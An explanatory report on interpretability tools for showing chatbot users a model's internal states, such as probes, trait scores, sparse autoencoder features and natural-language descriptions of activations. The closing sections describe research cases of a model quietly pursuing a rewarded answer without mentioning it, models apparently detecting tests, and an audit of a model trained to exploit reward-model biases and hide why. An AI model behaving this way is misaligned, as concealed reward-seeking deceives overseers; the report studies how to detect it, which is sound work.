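# Showing AI users a model's internal states, unchosen answers and priority weights: feasibility and usefulness

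## What a language model computes and what its user sees

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A user types a request and receives one finished answer, which shows little of the computation behind it. The model's intermediate results may include an estimate of who the user is. The model also assigns some probability to many replies it never gives, and its training has made it favor certain aims, such as caution, over others. Researchers can extract parts of this information, and a few have shown it to end users, meaning people who use an AI system for their own purposes and have no training in how it works. Whether these displays are accurate and whether they help end users are separate questions.

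Most users misunderstand how a chatbot produces its answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a separate analysis of their published data, only 28% knew that a chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. The figures for regular users were almost the same, at 27% and 44%. This matters here because someone who thinks a chatbot looks up a single stored answer has no reason to wonder what else it could have answered, or what it assumed about them.

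### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks, "I have $8,000. Should I pay off my student loan or invest it?" Call this the savings question. Economists already study real advice of this kind. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulates what would happen to people who followed a model's suggestions. In one worked case, an employed 26-year-old has $62,223 a year after tax, and the simulation converts the model's written advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for diversified stocks.

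Before a model processes the savings question, software splits it into tokens, the units of text that the model reads. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has its own way of splitting text. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside a model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its two models, which anyone can download.

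The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, then revises these lists in a series of layers. The list at a given layer and position in the text is called an activation. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,880 numbers. A mechanism called attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the activations near the end of the savings question can combine the sum, the loan and the tone of the request. If the question were 18 tokens long, its activations would contain about 1.9 million numbers before the model produced the first word of its reply.

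At the top of the stack, the model converts the last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Writing z for the scores, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator of the chatbot chooses. The full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the reply to the savings question could open with only three tokens: "Start" (as in "Start with an emergency fund"), "What" (as in "What is the interest rate on the loan?") and "Invest". With invented scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, and T at 1, the probabilities come to 47%, 43% and 10%. At a T of 0.5 "Invest" drops to about 3%, and as T approaches zero the top token wins every time.

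The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, the model works only from its trained parameters and the text so far. If the software draws "Start", every later step builds on that word, and the reply that would have opened with a question is never generated.

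The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if each token in a 200-token answer had a probability of 90%, that exact answer would turn up less than once in a billion attempts. The gist of the advice recurs from one attempt to the next, but the exact wording hardly ever does. Anyone who wants to show users the alternatives therefore has to decide which texts count as the same answer.

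Many recent models also write reasoning text before they answer, using the same loop. The gpt-oss models label each message with a "channel", which the surrounding software uses to determine who should see it. There are separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the answer shown to the user. Reasoning text consists of ordinary sampled tokens, so displaying it would show the user more of the model's output, but not its activations or the tokens it could have sampled instead.

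### What stays out of sight

The chat window does not show the model's activations. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes how the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas became curious about them after asking ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine forms; when she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine ones. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg suspected that the system held some internal model of the user's gender. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu et al., 2024), they and their colleagues used probes, small classifiers that each predict one property from an activation, to find signals for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B.

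For the savings question, an ideal view of the activations might show that the model represents this user as young and cautious with money. That detail is invented, but models' financial advice can vary with the user's gender. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) compares the advice that language models give to men and women in India. Men often received larger savings targets or targets set as a percentage of income, while women received smaller, more basic ones. In one pair of examples, the man was told to build an emergency fund of six months' essential expenses, and the woman was told to build one of at least three months'. In another, he was told to save at least 10% of his monthly income, and she was told to save a little each month, "even if it is just Rs. 100". Each piece of advice looks sensible to the person who gets it, and the woman could not tell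 from her own chat that a man had received a different target.

An ideal view would also show the continuations that the model did not produce. In the invented numbers above, an opening that asked for the interest rate was only four percentage points less likely than the one the model produced, but the finished answer doesn't show this. The rate matters because paying off a loan that charges 9% saves a certain 9% a year, which few investments can promise, while a loan at 3% makes investing look far better. A user who learned that the chatbot had nearly asked for the rate would have a strong hint to look it up.

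The last thing users cannot see is how the model balances its aims, which is harder to locate. OpenAI first trained the gpt-oss models to predict text, on trillions of tokens, and then trained them further to reason, use tools and refuse a wide range of illicit requests. This later training also taught them that when instructions conflict, system messages take priority over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. That part of the balance is written down, but it does not determine how a reply to an ordinary request should trade caution against directness. Training shapes that trade-off too, and its effects are spread across the model's parameters, of which the larger model has about 117 billion. The software does not look up a weight for caution at any step in processing the savings question.

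An ideal view would still show that weight. In the invented case, it would show that the model gave caution more weight than directness, which is why the user got advice about emergency funds and no direct answer about the loan. The user could then ask for one.

### Four tests

Each of these views has to pass four tests before it is worth a place on the screen:

- Can someone obtain it, for this model and this answer?
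- Is it faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what was in the model or what caused the output?
- Does an end user understand it?
- Does it improve what the user then does?

Many views of a model's computation can't be built for lack of access. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for studying a model's internals need its parameters and activations, so only the companies that run proprietary models can use these methods on them.

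Access to a model's internal states does not guarantee an accurate view of what caused its output. The logit lens, which turns an intermediate activation into the words it lies closest to, is easy to run on an open model. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for philosophy students, one participant gave a model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several middle layers before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This does not establish that a stereotype about women in aviation nearly decided the output. The next layer may overwrite a word that ranks first at one layer, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

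Researchers establish that an internal state affects a model's answers by changing that state. Chen and colleagues shifted their chatbot's activations toward low socioeconomic status and asked about travel to Hawaii. Before the change, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights; afterwards, it claimed that no direct flights existed. This is good evidence that the property their probes identified influences answers. A reading can be faithful to the model in this sense even when the model is wrong about the user. When Chen and colleagues let people try a display of these readings, one man found that it classified him as a woman. The display accurately reflected the chatbot's mistake, since the chatbot was recommending dresses to him.

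A faithful view of a model's computation can still confuse its user. In activation patching, the user copies an activation from one run of the model into another and watches whether the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues' tool lets users do this by dragging a cell across the screen. When a user moves one activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum, the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris. This shows that the copied activation was enough, in that setting, to produce the new output. Yet one participant in their study spent a long time dragging and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". When a patch doesn't change the output, a researcher learns that the relevant information is elsewhere, but a newcomer cannot tell that result from a broken tool. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues treat understandability as independent of faithfulness.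 Conversely, a chatbot's own explanation of its answer is easy to read, but Chen and colleagues regard such explanations as highly unreliable.

Even a view that is both faithful and understood may not improve the user's decision. Suppose the savings display showed "user: cautious, 80%", the reading was accurate, and the user fully understood it. The display still would not include the interest rate. The user might feel that the advice suited them and follow it more confidently, whatever the loan cost. Orgad and colleagues, citing work by Spillner and others, report that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance on a task, and they call for studies with human subjects to find out when they do.

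Such studies are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large scholarly database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included one. Suh and colleagues concede that a keyword search will miss some studies, but note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. Many of the evaluations they read did little more than ask participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no. The answers show whether participants liked the explanation, but they are weak evidence that participants understood it and no evidence about their decisions.

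### Whose tools these are

One reason for the gap is that most of the tools were made for people other than end users. Orgad and colleagues group audiences by what each would do with an explanation. Developers want to remove a behaviour or fix the training data, and need detailed analysis of individual examples. Policymakers and auditors enforce rules and need summaries of the whole system. End users have to decide whether to trust or override an answer, or to adjust their own behaviour, and need a high-level reason in human terms, perhaps with controls for steering the model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding how models work in general from giving a user a comprehensible reason for one output, which the user can then contest.

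The difference goes beyond vocabulary, because researchers and auditors work with many prompts at once. The gap between men's and women's savings advice in India is visible only across many answers, and Lincroft and colleagues stress that conclusions from the logit lens and from patching also depend on aggregating results across prompts. The person with 8,000 dollars has one prompt and one answer. A method that is right on average can mislead in that single case, and the user has no way to run the few hundred other prompts.

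The more familiar obstacle is users' lack of expertise. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes an "accessibility gap" in which tools for analysing a model's inner workings are so complex that only specialists can use them. Ten of the thirteen philosophy students in the logit-lens workshop said they had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the coloured grids in which researchers usually present such results. Chen and colleagues argue that interpretability research will fall short of making AI safer and more effective unless lay users can use its methods too.

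It is less clear how much lay users want this. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) analyzed the risks that chatbot users report, and complaints about opaque or impractical explanations made up 1.23% of the total. Many people needed an explanation only when the stakes were high and they had to check the answer. One of them wrote, "Probably an average user wants summaries, not the entire thinking logic."

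## Showing internal states as scores on a fixed list of concepts

Nobody can read an activation directly, since it consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The simplest substitute is a score beside a familiar word, such as "age: adult, 92%" or "sycophantic: 0.4". Researchers can produce such scores in several ways, all of which need a list of concepts fixed before the conversation starts. Lists that designers write by hand tend to be short. A training algorithm can produce a list of tens of thousands of concepts, which a second model then has to label. The logit lens uses the model's own vocabulary as its list.

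### Probes for the model's picture of its user

Chen and colleagues displayed their readings of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a dashboard called TalkTuner. To train its probes, they needed conversations with people whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. For a male user, they instructed the model to make sure the conversation reflected his gender.

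To read an attribute, the software appends an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The probe takes the activation at the last token of that sentence, a list x of 5,120 numbers, and combines it with a list of learned weights θ:

p = σ(x · θ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The dot means the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until p is near 1 for conversations in one category, such as older adults, and near 0 for the rest. Each category has its own probe. Every attribute on the dashboard starts as "unknown", and later the user sees the top category with a percentage beside it.

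To test whether these attributes affect answers, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers could plausibly depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, shifting its activations along a probe's direction toward one category for one answer and toward the opposite category for the other, and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the categories. They also trained a second kind of probe, the control probe, on the activation at the end of the user's message, without the appended sentence.

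| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probe | GPT-4 correct after shift with reading probe | GPT-4 correct after shift with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 97% |

GPT-4 would have been right about half the time by guessing, so both kinds of probe found directions that influence answers. The control probes were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better at changing the replies, so the direction that best reveals an attribute is not quite the same as the one that best controls the answer. The shift was artificial, and the team had tuned its strength on other questions. The result shows that the model responds to a deliberate shift along the gender direction, but it does not show whether the smaller differences between real users change its answers.

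The accuracy figures also call for caution. The imaginary conversations contained clues by design, so a probe could score well simply because the wording revealed the answer. GPT-4, which saw only the text, agreed with the assigned gender in 93% of cases and the assigned socioeconomic status in 95%, almost as often as the probes did. But Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rises in later layers, which suggests to them that the probes pick up more than the raw text.

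Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to judge such cases. The method first measures how well simple inputs predict the attribute (the floor) and how well the full input could predict it (the ceiling). It then works out how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scored 0.94, word counts alone reached 0.90 and the full text allowed 0.98, U would be 0.5. The 0.94 would then look much less impressive. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies this way, including one on the demographics of a model's users. Some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

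Conversations with real people also contain fewer clues about the user than invented ones do. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using real conversations whose writers had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes. They scored the probes with F1, a measure that penalises both missing members of a group and wrongly assigning people to it. When a probe separated two equally large groups, the best scores were around 70 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. With all the groups in the data, the best scores were around 40. This is not a direct retest of Chen and colleagues' work, because the models, attributes and scoring differ, but scores this low are a poor basis for showing an unfamiliar user a confident percentage.

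One remedy is to give the probe a "no information" category. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status that have one. The savings question mentions a student loan, which hints at the user's age, but nothing in it indicates gender, so a good dashboard would keep showing "unknown" for gender.

### Trait directions

A display can also score the chatbot. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents an MIT Media Lab interface that scores Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The researchers obtained each trait's direction by subtracting one average from another, instead of training a probe for each trait.

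For the empathy direction, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five pairs of opposite system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives an example pair in which one prompt calls for deep understanding and genuine care and the other for detachment and a focus on facts. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait. In the earlier version, one question was how the chatbot would support a close friend who had just lost their job.

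Llama answered every question under every prompt, giving 400 replies per trait. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies, and the team discarded those that did not clearly express the intended side of the trait. For each remaining reply, they averaged the activations over all its tokens. They then averaged these results separately for the empathetic and unempathetic replies. The empathy direction, v, is the empathetic average minus the unempathetic average.

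When a user sends a message, the software takes the activation a at its last token, just before the reply begins, and computes the trait score:

s = a · v / ‖v‖²

Here ‖v‖² is the squared length of v. For example, if each activation had only two numbers, a = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1) would give a · v = 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and ‖v‖² = 2² + 1² = 5, so s = 4/5 = 0.8. This means the part of the activation that points along the trait direction is 0.8 times as long as v.

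Whether 0.8 is a high empathy score depends on how the average empathetic and unempathetic replies score, so the raw number alone does not support reading it as "fairly empathetic". Suppose the average activation was (3, 2) for empathetic replies and (1, 1) for unempathetic ones. Their difference is (2, 1), as before, and the two averages score 1.6 and 0.6. A user's conversation at 0.8 would then lie close to the unempathetic average. For toxicity, the two averages might score 0.2 and −0.8, which would make 0.8 extreme. Dividing by ‖v‖² puts the two averages 1 apart, but it does not fix where on the scale they lie or how far beyond them real conversations can score.

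Karny and colleagues therefore measured a range for each trait. They wrote system prompts intended to push the trait as high and as low as possible, then used them to simulate conversations with the user's messages in ten random orders. The highest and lowest scores at any turn became the ends of the scale. The interface splits each trait into two opposite labels, so a rescaled score of −0.3 on empathy appears as 0.3 "unempathetic" and 0 "empathetic". A reading of 0.7 "toxic" measures the chatbot's state relative to the most toxic state in those simulations, not the probability of a toxic reply.

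The software reads the activation before the reply starts, so the display can update while the user waits. The scores for the savings question would therefore be the same whether the software went on to sample "Start" or "What" as the first word. They describe the model's state before it answers, but a user could easily mistake them for a rating of the answer.

### How far the trait scores have support

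To validate the scores, the MIT team had Claude write ten system prompts at each of ten levels of every trait, from 1 (the extreme opposite) to 10 (the maximum). They computed scores on 20 questions for each prompt, then fitted a straight line between level and score. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.90) for all six traits. The team used activations from layer 11 because that layer gave the highest R² in this test, so the figure may be slightly inflated.

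Three people, one of them an author, also rated a sample of 60 system prompts on the same 1-to-10 scale without help from the model. Their ratings differed from the intended level by 0.99 points on average, which is reasonable agreement for something as subjective as empathy.

Neither check compares the scores with what the chatbot said. The validation treats the level Claude was given as an instruction as the "true" level, and the human raters read the system prompts, not Llama's replies. If a prompt demanded great honesty and Llama flattered the user anyway, a high honesty score would still count as correct. The system prompt also describes the trait shortly before the software takes its reading, so part of the R² may reflect the wording of the instruction. TalkTuner's imaginary users present the same problem. A stricter test would have people rate the replies without seeing the prompts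 and compare those ratings with the scores. This gap matters because the team later used the scores as the answer key when measuring how well people understood the chatbot.

In another check, closer to ordinary use, they simulated conversations in which the user's messages were meant to bring out one trait at a time, and recorded how far that trait's score moved. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the empathy score rose by 0.66 on average, but the sycophancy score rose by only 0.06. Llama may not have become much more sycophantic, or the score may have missed the change. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it again compares scores with the traits the messages were meant to bring out. Sycophancy is probably the most important trait to watch when someone asks about money, but it has the weakest evidence that its score rises when the trait does.

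### Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

A sparse autoencoder produces a much longer list, and nobody has to choose its entries. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The autoencoder takes an activation x and outputs strengths z, one for each direction in its dictionary. Each of these directions is a feature. Training rewards reconstructing x closely from z and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. The set has about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

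The features come without names. To label one, software collects passages that activate it, and a language model describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the accuracy of those predictions determines the label's score. The label is therefore based only on the text that activates the feature, not on how the feature affects the model's output.

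Some labels match how their features behave. Ronge and colleagues found a feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" that was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink. But another feature, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket". The feature evidently responds to the letters "coff". Two other layers also have features with the same label, and the three features behave differently.

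A display for the savings question would run into this problem. One feature in the set, labeled "financial and regulatory terms related to government policies and economic frameworks", is active on 96.55% of all tokens, so it would light up for a question about football as readily as for one about student loans. Another, "monetary values and financial information", reaches its maximum on the marker that opens every text. Its label is at least partly right, because amplifying the feature pushes the output toward money. But if a designer scaled the bar to the feature's maximum, as the MIT team did with its traits, the bar for an actual sum of money might be too short to notice.

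Ronge and colleagues present these as examples and do not estimate how common they are. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) counted cases of the opposite error, in which a feature fails to activate when its concept is present. They took features from a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages resembling those that activate each feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Most did well, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges found the passages that failed to activate a feature almost as similar to the originals as genuine examples were.

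So about 6% of features look trustworthy but often fail, even after the team excluded rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate when a narrower one, such as "algebra", is active. In a savings display, a bar for "debt" might stay empty because a feature for student loans was active instead, and the user would conclude that the model had ignored the debt.

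Some researchers doubt that the dictionaries recover the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured around 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activity patterns they had restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. A plausible, high-scoring label is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to anything the model has learned.

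Long conversations add a further difficulty. According to *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), standard sparse autoencoders treat each token's activation as independent of earlier ones and assume that about the same number of features is enough throughout a text. Real activations violate both assumptions. In the models studied, up to 80% of the variation in an activation was predictable from the preceding 500 tokens, and activations carried more information as the text went on. These autoencoders handle slowly changing information badly, such as a user's worry about money that builds up over ten messages. The paper proposes separating the predictable part of each activation from the new part before looking for features.

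### The logit lens, and patching as a check

The logit lens takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the step that normally turns the model's last activation into token scores, producing a ranked list of tokens. It needs no labels or training. Lincroft and colleagues show the result for a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. At layer 20, the activation at the word "Tower" yields "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third. Early layers often produce words with no apparent relation to the topic, while later layers converge on the final answer.

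That step belongs to the last layer, so it gives only an approximation at earlier layers. Some researchers fit a correction for each layer, but this takes extra work for every model. Lincroft and colleagues accepted the loss of accuracy so that their tool could run on many models.

A ranked list shows which concepts an activation resembles. Activation patching tests whether the model uses that activation, and it takes three runs. The first runs a source prompt and stores its activations. The second runs a target prompt that differs from the source as little as possible. The third repeats the target prompt with one of its activations replaced by the stored one. Even when the answer switches, as it did in the Colosseum example, other layers or positions may carry the same information, and a different pair of prompts may depend on different ones. Researchers therefore repeat the swap across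 layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

Neither method suits requests for advice. The lens works best when the next word is predictable and fits into a single token, which rules out most of what people write. For the savings question, it would trace how the model reached "Start" and might not show the loan at all. To use patching, someone would have to write two versions of the question that differ only in the loan's interest rate, say 3% and 9%, and ask for a one-word answer. Copying the activation at the rate from one run into the other could show whether the advice depended on the rate. This would be a sensible experiment, but not on the user's actual question, which gave no interest rate.

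### Information the model holds but does not use

For every readout here, an activation may contain information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, explains that an accurate probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect. Even if the activation does contain the property, later layers may never use it.

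*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines a small model that works on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, a measure of distance, and the top of the stack (the most recent bracket still open) from the model's activations. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's access to the top of the stack made performance collapse. A display of all three scores would have been accurate, but two of them would have been irrelevant to the output.

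Probes can also read a concept accurately from activations that no longer affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes read the count very well from certain final-layer activations, but patching those activations no longer changed the prediction. Patching in the middle layers did flip the prediction, although probes found little information about the count there. A designer who made the natural choice of the layer with the most accurate probe would have displayed activations that no longer affected the prediction.

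*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a language-model probe that classifies statements as true or false. It broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features and removed groups of them to see which changed the model's behaviour. The features closest to the probe's direction often weren't the ones that changed it. Choosing features by both activity and closeness changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as choosing by closeness alone, but still in only 17.6% of cases. The study concludes that a probe's weights alone can't show which features the model uses, and that finding out requires intervention.

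By this standard, TalkTuner has better support than most such displays because Chen and colleagues intervened on the model. Karny and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that trait directions influence behaviour, while their own checks compare scores with prompts and messages. In both cases, the causal evidence is about the direction in general and does not establish that the score on the screen shaped the answer beside it.

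### What the list leaves out

An accurate score for a property the model uses can still be the wrong thing to show, because the designers chose the list before they knew what the user would ask. Chen and colleagues first included a non-binary gender category but removed it after finding that their generated conversations and classifiers confused it with sexual orientation. Since "male" and "female" have separate probes, the system can still score both low, but it has no label for what that means.

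The MIT lists changed between versions too. The 2026 interface lacks the 2025 version's score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Karny and colleagues limited the newer interface to six traits to avoid overwhelming users, which is a fair reason, but someone who watched those six bars while asking for financial advice would get no warning about invented facts.

A sensible list of concepts can miss much of what affects a model's answers, as results from Neplenbroek and colleagues show. They added questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of real conversations and compared the answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. The best predictor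 of the advice was the topic of the earlier conversation, such as a job search or travel.

A dashboard that showed only age, gender, education and socioeconomic status would have omitted the topic, which was the strongest influence the study found. A designer could now add a bar for it. The savings question would need a different entry, showing that the model had no interest rate to work with, and neither TalkTuner nor the MIT interface has one.

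## Describing internal states in ordinary language

A free-text description needs no fixed list of concepts. In principle, software could read the activation just before the reply to the savings question and print something like "young borrower, loan rate unknown, general advice likely". Researchers now train language models to write such descriptions from another model's activations. The descriptions are easy to read, but many of their details are invented.

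### Asking questions about an activation

The activation oracles that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced in December 2025 answer questions. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, with extra training that lets it accept activations alongside text. Someone who wants to know about an activation writes a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the first question mark is a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation to whatever the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

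h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation being studied. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations from different layers have a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples whose answers they knew from the text that produced the activations. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to reproduce up to 20 tokens from before or after the activations.

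The harder tests used information that was missing from the text. In one, the team read activations from 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each of which gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The words did not appear in the prompts, so the oracle probably got them from the activations. But most of its answers were still wrong, and nothing in them showed which. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and they note that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

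A question can also suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores of oracles trained for comparison by as much as 10 percentage points. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unfounded rationale about memorable brand names. An end user who already suspects something would be especially exposed to this problem. Someone who asked "Did it think I was bad with money?" might get a plausible yes prompted by the question itself.

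### A round trip through English

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation without needing a question about it. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The activation reconstructor receives only this description and is used to reconstruct the original activation. If the result is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the activation's information.

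Writing h for the activation, AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, training shrinks the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations. The team measures progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always produces h̄. If that error were 0.40 and the loss were 0.10, the FVE would be 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

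This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. In early experiments, some pairs began producing garbled text while their FVE went up. The team therefore trained both parts on example summaries first. They cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This initial training alone brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

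Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalized it for straying too far from its earlier style. Meanwhile, the reconstructor kept learning to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The FVE rose to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions still get their format, and possibly some biases, from what Claude imagined a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this but did not study it closely.

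In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer described a humorous children's verse about an animal and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the likely ending. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### Changing the rhyme, and other tests

To test whether the model's choice of rhyme depended on this state, the team edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the team subtracted the original's activation from the edited version's. When they scaled the difference and added it to the model's activation at the line break, the rhyme changed in about half the attempts. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".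 Others were broken, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since "mouse" was in the edited text, the added direction may have just made the model more likely to write that word, whatever it had planned. The team avoided this problem in another experiment, where they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. Because the edit contained no numbers, this is better evidence than the rhyme experiment that the description captured something the choice depended on. The setup is fragile, though, and the original behaviour did not appear when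 the team tried it through Anthropic's public API.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English request in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, descriptions of its internal states referred to Russian well before the reply began. The request mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They later found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. A user who received the Russian reply could have learned from the descriptions that the model was treating them as a Russian speaker.

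Some descriptions concern things nobody can observe, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these indirectly by comparing tests with ordinary use, pushing the model's activations toward or away from suspicion, and rewriting test prompts to look more natural. Each time, the amount of suspicion in the descriptions changed as expected. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the post that announced the method, reports signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. The tests show that the descriptions track some real difference, but "suspicion" may be the wrong name for it.

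The most practical test was an auditing game. Its target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The target model had learned to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

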